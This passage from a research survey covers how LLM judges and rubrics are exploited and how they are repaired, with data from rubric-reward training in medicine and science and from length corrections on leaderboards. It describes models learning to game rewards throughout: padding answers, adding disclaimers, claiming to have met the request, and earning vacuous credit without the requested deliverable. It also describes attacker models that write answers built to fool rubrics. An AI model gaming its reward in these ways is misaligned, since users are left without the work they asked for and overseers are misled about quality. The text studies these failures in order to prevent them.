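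The rubric's mistake here was to always require the requested item, a rule that can reward an answer for inventing it. In the supplier example, if the notes leave out the order number and the rubric requires one, an email with a made-up number would outscore an email that leaves a marked blank and asks the user to fill it in. A criterion for the deliverable must therefore specify what a good answer does when the user hasn't supplied enough information.

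Qin and colleagues compared eleven rubric writers on 150 of the tasks. They also report results on 45 difficult tasks, chosen because attacks had succeeded against rubrics from at least two of three earlier models. On these 45, they tried adding an instruction that the rubric should reward faithful handling of the evidence. The table gives the exploitation rates for four of the models.

| Model writing the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 difficult tasks | Difficult tasks, with instruction |
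|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 82% | Not tested |

The 150-task figures better indicate how often these rubrics fail on this benchmark, because the difficult set consists of tasks where earlier rubrics had failed. The instruction lowered all three rates, but only Sonnet 5's improvement was statistically significant, and that was before correcting for three comparisons. Reference rubrics that followed the certificates were never exploited on the 45 difficult tasks. This shows that a rubric can block these attacks, though the result is partly due to the test's design, because the same certificates are also used to determine whether an attack counts.

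The exploitation rate depends heavily on which model checks the answers against the certificates. With one set of rubrics, attacks and scores held fixed, it was 33.3% when Opus 5 did the checking, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The results also vary when the same model writes the rubric again. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each difficult task, and on 27 of the 45 tasks attacks succeeded against some of the six but not others. If a developer tests one draft and then generates a new rubric for use, the test doesn't show whether the new rubric can be exploited.

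### Repairing criteria that attackers exploit

In *PReMISE*, which Amazon published in May 2026, Roy, Pujari and colleagues use attacks to repair reusable rubrics, which apply to many requests. They audit the judge and rubric together because the same judge gives different scores under different rubrics. In one example, a rubric asks only for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. A judge using it might approve a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return a product when the shop's policy allows 30.

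The audit covers four properties:

- Structural adequacy is whether each criterion is well formed. Three models check, for example, that it measures one thing and that a judge can assess it from the answer.
- Reliability is whether scores stay the same across different judges, repeated runs and rewordings of the rubric.
- Preference fit is how well the rubric helps a judge predict which answers people preferred.
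- Adversarial robustness is how well the rubric resists answers that satisfy its wording but violate its intent.

To measure robustness, an attacking model writes 500 answers aimed at each criterion. A judge scores them from 0 to 10, and a separate verifying model examines the high-scoring ones. The verified fool rate is

VFR = (attacks that score at least 7 and that the verifier confirms violate the criterion's intent) / (all attacks)

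None of the six rubric-building methods that Roy and colleagues compared was best on all four properties. Rubrics from Inverse CAI had the second-highest agreement between judges but also the highest fool rate, 51.7%, so agreement between judges is no evidence that a rubric is hard to cheat. A low fool rate can also be misleading. Auto-Rubric had the lowest, 29.7%, but on one dataset its criteria applied to only 3% of requests on average, which left the attacker few criteria to exploit.

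When attacks expose a weakness, a model rewrites the criterion using seven permitted operations.

| Operation | Problem | Example of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability gate | The criterion applies to irrelevant requests | Give no points for complete code unless the user asked for code |
| Do-not-reward clause | The judge rewards surface features | Give no credit for headings that add no meaning |
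| Maximum-score cap | An answer scores well despite a fatal flaw | Give at most 2 out of 5 if a checkable claim is false |
| Decomposition | One criterion covers several qualities | Score helpfulness, accuracy and safety separately |
| Abstract-to-observable rewrite | The wording is too abstract | Replace "good reasoning" with stated assumptions and steps |
| False-positive anchor | A known trick fools the judge | State that listing paper titles doesn't show expertise |
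| Non-compensation rule | Other points make up for a core failure | Cap the total at 2 if correctness scores below 3 |

Several of these operations would lower the supplier guide's score. A do-not-reward clause would reduce its mark for structure, and a non-compensation rule could cap its total for lacking an email. But the operations only edit a rubric's existing criteria and can't add a requirement it omits. The rules also forbid the model from inventing new operations, so that it can't quietly broaden the rubric.

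Roy and colleagues also tried another repair that keeps only the criteria on which the answers people preferred usually scored higher. The table compares the repairs on rubrics that PReMISE derived from four collections of human preferences. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when judges agree perfectly.

| Version of the rubric | Fool rate | Agreement between judges | Accuracy on human preferences |
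|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Edited, with a limit on lost reliability | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
| Edited for robustness alone | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |
| Criteria selected by human preference | 43.2% | 0.499 | 68.6% |

The edits made the rubrics harder to cheat but didn't make judges better at predicting preferences. Selecting criteria by preference raised accuracy, but only to about what judges reached with no rubric. Accuracy averaged 68.5% with the selected criteria and 68.7% with no rubric, excluding one setting in which a judge often failed to return a usable verdict without a rubric. A rubric may still be worth having because it makes the reasons for a score visible, but these results don't show that it helps judges choose between two answers.

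Agreement with human preferences is also a doubtful measure of task completion, since people may prefer a polished answer. One of the 20 criteria derived from the Arena-Expert collection requires every component the user explicitly requested. Others require a consistent visual layout, tables for comparisons and as many facts per sentence as possible. The guide could do well on several of these and fail only the criterion about requested components.

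The fool rates are approximate. When three people labelled 42 high-scoring answers, the verifier flagged 16 of the 19 that the majority judged to be cheating, but it also flagged six that the majority did not. Roy and colleagues call the fool rate a lower bound because a stronger attacker might succeed more often, but the verifier's false positives inflate the rate.

### Adding what the rubric left out

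Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, published in October 2026, describe a method called RubricArmor that can add missing criteria. It works on the rubric for a single request, before anyone uses that rubric in training:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect, and names the defect.
2. A judge scores the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
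3. Another model confirms that the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to detect the defect.
5. The judge scores the same answer again. The revision is kept only if the answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model agrees that the revision detects the defect and preserves the other valid criteria.

The process repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

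That repair catches only one of countless possible errors. A missing deliverable is easier to cover. Once an attack with the supplier guide has led to the criterion "contains an email that cancels the order", the same criterion catches any other guide, template or essay submitted instead of the email.

However, the condition for accepting a repair is weak, because any loss of points is enough. RubricArmor weights all criteria equally. Suppose a rubric has criteria for clarity, structure, tone and accuracy, and the repair adds a fifth for the email. The guide's score drops from 4 out of 4 to 4 out of 5, so the repair passes. But a plain email that meets the new criterion and fails on structure and tone scores 3 out of 5 and still loses to the guide. The attack exposed the missing criterion, but the repaired rubric still needs a gate or a larger weight for it.

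Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers from three benchmarks, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. Across nine sets of pairs, RubricArmor's rubrics ranked the better answer higher an average of 77.09% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 70.11% for rubrics written in one attempt and 73.97% for the best rival method. On Chat-Hard, the part of RewardBench that includes LLMBar's pairs and so comes closest to the supplier example, the gain over one-attempt rubrics was smaller, from 74.67% to 78.73%.

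Their other comparisons show that writing out a complete bad answer helps. When the attacking model only described possible defects, average accuracy was 71.69%, and accuracy on Chat-Hard fell to 69.08%, lower than with rubrics written in one attempt. When the model wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate defect, the average was 72.80%. The full method did better than either and barely lengthened the rubrics, raising the average number of criteria on JudgeBench from 4.36 to 4.66.

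In the main experiment, a single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects, and made and reviewed the repairs. If it accepts a guide in place of an email, it won't confirm the defect and the rubric will stay the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes at this step can carry over into the rubric. A developer who already knows what the deliverable is can supply the failing answer directly instead of relying on the model for that part of the test.

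They also used the rubrics as rewards to train three small models on 2,000 requests. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that adjust for length or style. GPT-4.1 judged the trained models' answers, so these results show another LLM judge's preference and don't establish that people found the requested work in those answers more often.

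## Training experiments in which the rubric is the reward

Ranking the guide above the email is a single mistake if a developer uses the rubric only to compare finished answers, but if the rubric supplies the reward in training, the same mistake makes the model more likely to write guides in future. Over thousands of requests, training can find and reinforce easy ways to earn points. This exposes requirements that the rubric leaves out or the judge fails to enforce.

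### From rubric score to reward

Like Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards*, most of the experiments below turn rubric scores into rewards with the group comparison described earlier. The method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and it gives answer *i* the advantage

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*R*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*) / *σ*

where *R*<sub>i</sub> is its rubric score, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

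Because GRPO divides by *σ*, a small difference in scores can count as much as a large one. If four of eight answers score 0.80 and the other four score 0.78, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four had scored 1 and four had scored 0. When eight guides differ only in the neatness of their headings, GRPO can push the model towards neater headings as strongly as it would towards writing the email.

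Training raises the rubric score directly, so a rising score doesn't show that the answers are improving. Researchers therefore need a second measure that isn't used in training.

### False credit from the training judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Scale AI, May 2026) uses two such measures to separate judge error from faults in the rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science requests. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics, each specific to one request. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

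A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Only the judge differed, so the gap between the two sets of marks measures judge error. The panel models also compared answers without the rubrics, to look for faults in the rubrics themselves.

Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit, and calculated

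exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's apparent improvement was false credit. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

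The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge gave false credit in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The table applies the three kinds to a supplier criterion that requires "an email that cancels the order and gives the order number".

| Kind of false credit | Share | What the judge accepts | In the supplier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 36.0% | Part of a requirement that has several parts | An email that cancels but gives no order number |
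| Implicit | 34.6% | Something the answer never states | A guide whose advice implies what the email would say |
| Imprecise | 29.4% | Related content or the right general topic | A guide that is about cancellation emails |

The weak judge gave false credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the three kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. A better judge therefore makes fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds, so a developer who upgrades the judge still has to watch for all three.

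A more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better-trained model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that mark each criterion true or false with judges that mark it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, marks from 0 to 10 produced the higher-scoring model in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate in all four settings where the team measured accuracy. The finer marks produced fewer ties, which gave GRPO more differences to learn from. However, a stronger judge scored the trained models using rubrics, so these comparisons can't reveal a fault in the rubrics.

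### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

Reducing judge error didn't solve the problem in the Scale AI experiments. After the medical run with the strong judge, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 requests. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Both comparisons had a clear majority winner on 432 requests, and on 304 of those the panel favoured the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

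The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges had no rubric for the particular request, but their prompt defined all five qualities, two of which penalise padding and tangents. It also instructed them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those standards are sensible, but they count against long answers, so the 78.4% partly reflects the prompt. It also reflects models' preferences. The team checked the panel's marks on individual criteria against human experts, but no doctors chose between the trained and untrained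 answers.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation based on the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. A presence-based criterion gives points when an answer contains something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. An absence-based criterion checks that the answer avoids a fault, such as a false statement or a fabricated detail. When a language model sorted 12,956 criteria into these kinds, presence-based ones accounted for 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones for 8.6%.

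Training raised the share of presence-based criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Among different versions of the model's answer to the same request, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but false claims didn't make up a larger share of all claims. So the number of errors may have risen simply because the model made more claims.

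The researchers describe this evidence as correlational because they didn't retrain with a different balance of criteria. They also ran each setting only once. On HealthBench, where presence-based criteria make up 76.1% of the weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of the requests with a clear majority winner. That fits the explanation, but HealthBench also has different requests and physician-written criteria.

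Moving weight from criteria that reward the presence of content to criteria that check for the absence of faults wouldn't by itself protect task completion. "Contains a sendable email" is a presence-based criterion, and a rubric could penalise every false statement and needless paragraph without requiring the email. The imbalance towards presence-based criteria helps to explain why training produces long answers, but it doesn't determine whether a rubric requires the deliverable.

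### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, reports a similar reversal and tests its causes by changing the reward. The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B, another small Alibaba model, on RubricHub's medical requests. Doubao-mini graded answers to produce the reward, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the final answers two scores. The ordinary HealthBench score uses many criteria specific to each request. The second, called the physician score here, uses criteria that clinicians agreed on, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear. Neither set of criteria appeared in the training rubrics.

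Training with the usual weighted sum raised the HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but the physician score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In repeat runs that the researchers checked every 50 steps, most of the drop came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when the physician score fell from 55.8 to 35.9. Average response length rose from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters.

One test request reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. The first requires an emergency referral that is brief and direct enough not to distract the user from seeking care. The second requires the model to ask for the missing facts that determine whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give advice for the likely possibilities.

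The physician score fell under all three judges, by 28 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 under GPT-5.6-luna, and only 8 under Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, where 1 would be perfect. Its agreement was lower on criteria about complex responses, at 0.45 against the average physician's 0.57, which is a reason for caution when the answers run to 10,000 characters.

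### What earns points before training

If the reward encourages padding, padding should raise the score even before the model learns to exploit it. To test this, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made small edits to the untrained model's answers in 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward. The table gives the changes in points out of 100. The first column uses the weighted sum. The second puts the same criteria, word for word, into conjunctive groups. The third uses ProRubric, the paper's full method, which also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause.

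| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, mentioning one more item raises the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowers it by 0.9. If the effects add, an answer that does both gains about 6 points. A guide could gain points the same way by listing "order number" and "delivery date" as things to mention, without using either in an email.

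Grouping the criteria removes most of the benefit of naming an item. ProRubric's failure clauses also penalize the needless test. But neither heavily penalizes deleting the key recommendation. In the seven versions of the medical reward that the paper tested, the deletion lowered the reward by at most 2.2 points, which isn't much larger than the effect of harmless rewording.

The average doesn't show why the loss is so small. Some answers may already have failed the relevant criteria, or may have repeated the deleted advice elsewhere. The judge may have missed the deletion, as judges often did in the omission tests on clinical notes. Whatever the reason, grouping the criteria did more to remove the reward for extra material than to penalise missing work.

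### Missing criteria or additive scoring

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes the reversal mainly to failures the rubric doesn't specify. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the reversal happens mainly because a weighted sum lets high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others. The second paper's controls are relevant to both explanations. Each row is the average of three training runs, except the row for the untrained model.

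| Model or change to training | HealthBench score | Physician score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, one added criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
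| ProRubric, one added criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Length alone doesn't explain the fall. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but raised the physician score by only about one point. A penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour raised the physician score to 49.3 at the highest setting, but the HealthBench score fell to 28.4, so the model had learned much less.

To check the data, the researchers trained a model to imitate RubricHub's sample answers instead of rewarding it by rubric. Its physician score rose to 66.3, so training on these requests doesn't inevitably lead to worse answers. But this control doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the model also had good answers to copy, which it didn't have under GRPO.

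When GPT-5.6-luna scored the final answers, it ranked the models in much the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the result doesn't depend on one evaluator. But this check doesn't test the reward, which came from Doubao-mini in these runs, so false credit during training could still account for part of the fall. In the Scale AI experiments, a stronger training judge roughly halved the decline in overall quality. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also sorted the criteria into groups and wrote ProRubric's descriptions, so it helped shape those rewards as well as scoring the results. In one run with groups and descriptions from a different model, the physician score was less than two points lower.

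The grouped version is the cleanest test of additive scoring because it keeps every criterion's wording. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. The overall-mark and ProRubric versions recovered slightly more, but they also go beyond the original criteria. A judge giving one overall mark can deduct points for a fault that no criterion mentions, and ProRubric's failure clauses add conditions that the original rubric lacked.

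The benefit may not come from the all-or-nothing rule. When the judge gave partial credit for each ProRubric group, the physician score was 36.3, almost the same as under the strict rule. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore doesn't claim that strict grouping is better. The successful versions all avoid scoring each small criterion separately and adding up the results. This is difficult for developers, because separate marks are the easiest to inspect.

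Changing the weights didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no points for formatting or duplicates, and penalised needless tests. But only 13.5% of the criteria counted as critical. If the original weights were roughly equal, critical criteria still held only about 38% of the available points after the change. The result shows that moderate reweighting can fail, but the researchers didn't test a gate or a single criterion with more than half the weight.

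The one added criterion is the best test of the missing-criteria explanation. It requires the answer to address what the user asked, stay within scope and suit the person asking, and it carried between a sixth and a third of the new total weight. Adding it to the weighted sum raised the physician score by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did. Adding it to ProRubric brought the score to 43.1. Both explanations therefore have experimental support. The two remedies worked better together than separately, but the score was still 11 points below the untrained model's.

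This support is limited because the added criterion requires nearly the same things as the physician criteria that measure success, which is why the paper doesn't count it as part of ProRubric. The criterion also seems to work by discouraging padding rather than by detecting missing work. The training judge marked it as failed on 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. Adding terms from the rubric to the answers raised the failure rate to 81.7%, but deleting an answer's key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. A developer who adds "answers what the user asked" to the supplier rubric might get shorter guides that still don't include an email. The criterion "Contains an email to the supplier that cancels the order" gives the judge something more definite to look for.

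### Domains where judges preferred the trained model

The reversal doesn't always occur. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained models with the weighted sum in science, dialogue and writing, then had two judges compare the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and cases where the judge's choice depended on the order of the answers.

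| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The judges seem to disagree in science because they weigh thoroughness differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, but when it scored criteria separately, it found that almost all of those preferred answers contained repetition or unhelpful material. It seems to have judged that their completeness mattered more than their length, while GPT-5.6-luna usually judged the opposite. Neither judge is plainly wrong, since a student may want a thorough explanation while a researcher in a hurry may not.

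In writing, both judges nearly always preferred the trained model. The researchers also scored all four domains on the same four general criteria, including whether an answer puts the user's main request first and leaves out material that doesn't help. On these criteria, additive training lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't settle on a reason, but suggest that writing models may integrate new material instead of appending it. Another possibility is that the text of a story or an essay is itself the requested work, so richer text is often what the user wanted.

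How well each remedy works also depends on the domain. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered only about 3 points on the four general criteria, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. On ResearchQA, whose scientific questions reward broad coverage, ProRubric scored slightly below the weighted sum, 61.1 against 62.9. If a user asks for every known method of measuring something, an answer that leaves out the obscure ones hasn't completed the task.

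### Penalising known tricks

Some developers keep the weighted sum and try to block the shortcuts that models find. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* recounts how He and colleagues, who created *AdvancedIF*, noticed that models trained on rubrics fooled the judge with stray text and long evaluations of their own work. The team then added a fixed set of criteria that penalise known tricks of this kind.

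In the supplier example, such a criterion could penalise a guide that ends with a claim to have fully met the request, but not the same guide without that claim. Somebody has to write a fixed list, and it covers only the tricks that people have already noticed. The list can protect a criterion for the email from a model that tries to persuade the judge to give credit, but the rubric still needs that criterion.

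### Changing the criteria at each step

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make shortcuts less reliable instead of listing them. At each training step, they remove a random share of the rubric's criteria and calculate the reward from the rest. All answers to the same request are scored with the same reduced rubric, so they can be compared fairly. If a tidy bulleted summary earns points only on some steps, training is less likely to teach the model to put one in every answer.

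They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, both scored answers to requests from other benchmarks. In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model and no dropout, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

Removing about half the criteria slowed the decline. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge's score was 30.1% on the medical benchmark, up from 28.2% with all criteria kept, and 57.4% on the science one, up from 50.4%. In medicine, the peak score was about the same either way, so the benefit came mainly from a smaller decline afterwards. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when all criteria were kept. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing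 none, and giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also did worse.

Yang and colleagues also tested a version that removes similar criteria together. If two criteria both reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of removal, removing them independently takes away both only 25% of the time, so the model usually still gets points for layout. Removing them as a pair takes away both half the time. The grouped version scored higher than ordinary dropout at every model size.

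Dropout has a drawback if one criterion matters more than the others. The supplier rubric would lose its only criterion for the email on half of the steps, and the guide would again have an advantage there. Averaged over many steps, dropout leaves the relative importance of the criteria unchanged, so it can't correct a weight that is too small. It also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. A developer could exempt the core criterion from removal, but the experiments didn't test that version.

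### Requiring the content behind the credit

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) address a failure they call vacuous credit, in which the judge awards a criterion's points even though the required information or action is entirely absent. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

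One test measured how much the credit depended on the content, using 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 removed everything needed to meet that criterion and left the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed general statements and left the required content, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content therefore lowered the rate of credit by only about 11 percentage points more than removing general statements did.

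These figures could be inflated if some answers lacked the required content from the start, or if GPT-5.5 didn't remove all of it. Fox and colleagues found it hard to delete every trace of a fact from a clinical note. Either way, the experiment shows that a judge using the supplier rubric might keep giving credit for the email after somebody deletes it, if the advice around it remains.

MetaRubric makes the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

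credit = min(satisfaction, content, support)

If a judge gives the guide 0.8 for satisfying the email criterion but 0.1 for containing an email, the credit is at most 0.1. The rule helps only if the judge notices that the email is missing when scoring the content. As a separate check, MetaRubric gives only the answer to a small reader model, which answers multiple-choice questions about facts the answer should contain. For example, the reader could identify which order the user is cancelling from a good email but not from a general guide.

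The method also rewords unclear criteria during training, gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model often fails, and trains on versions of requests with one important fact changed. With Qwen3-4B, the full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, from 72.4% under ordinary GRPO to 78.4%. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest cases, the score rose from 10.56 to 13.02. The PubMedQA result is more convincing because the questions have fixed answers, so scoring doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

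The requirement for content and evidence accounts for only part of the improvement. Removing it, along with a related limit on unsupported claims, lowered the HealthBench score by 1.22 points. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training method without MetaRubric's changes, scored 13.28 on the same measure, slightly higher than the full MetaRubric method. Fan and Yoon ran each setting once, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

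## Comparisons with human graders and with work that can be tested

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted a fault and checked whether a judge noticed it. Judges also score ordinary answers on leaderboards, in exams and in professional tasks, and researchers can compare those scores with people's decisions or with whether code works. People are an imperfect standard, because they like polish too. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and LLMs compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

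### How leaderboards estimate the effect of form

AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark in 2024, has 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate. The benchmark's creators did not correct for length at first, because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. Developers could therefore raise a model's win rate by having it write more.

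Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a regression, a statistical method for estimating how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome:

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is

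*φ* × tanh((*L*<sub>m</sub> − *L*<sub>b</sub>) / *s*)

where *L*<sub>m</sub> and *L*<sub>b</sub> are the lengths of the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of the difference, and *φ* is the estimated effect of length. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate. If the length term is 0.6 and the other two are 0, the win rate falls from 65% to 50%, so the model's whole lead came from length.

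They tested the correction by telling models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible.

| Model | Instruction | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Concise | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | Detailed | 24.4% | 30.3% |

The correction removed most of the difference for GPT-4 Turbo but much less for Claude 2.1, which still gained 12 points by giving more detail. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. On the leaderboard, an older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, while several open models with long answers fell eight.

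Developers can still influence the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. Dubois and colleagues found a cruder method: cutting bad answers down to a few characters so that the regression attributes their poor results to length. This raised one corrected win rate to 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. A safeguard reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

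Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects votes from people instead of using a judge. A visitor enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe a correction for these votes, which first appeared in August 2024 in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Their formula is

P(A beats B) = logistic(*β*<sub>A</sub> − *β*<sub>B</sub> + *γ*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + … + *γ*<sub>4</sub>*z*<sub>4</sub>)

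where each *β* is a model's strength, each *z* is a difference in style between the two answers, and each *γ* is the effect of that difference on votes. The four features are length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For length, they divide the difference by the combined length, so 520 words against 500 counts as about 0.02 and 40 against 20 as 0.33.

Length had the largest effect of the four. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

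Style may not have been the only reason for GPT-4o-mini's high rank. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviews its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and notes that GPT-4o-mini often used lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too many requests. A refusal doesn't contain the requested work, so some votes for GPT-4o-mini may have correctly judged task completion.

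### What the corrections can't separate

Length and quality often rise together. In a reasoning question, for example, Li and colleagues note that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. The regression may then attribute part of the improvement to length and remove it. They describe their analysis as observational and say randomised trials would be needed to settle the matter.

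The correction also assumes that length has the same effect for every request, though a user who asks for a full report wants more text than one who asks for a 150-word email. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many requests leave the expected length unclear, and proposes stating a length in the instruction and checking whether the answer keeps to it. Length then becomes a requirement of the task, and the grader no longer has to guess how much text the user wanted.

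Neither correction detects missing work. If voters or judges prefer the supplier guide for its warm tone, that preference still raises the model's estimated strength after the regression removes the effects of length and formatting.

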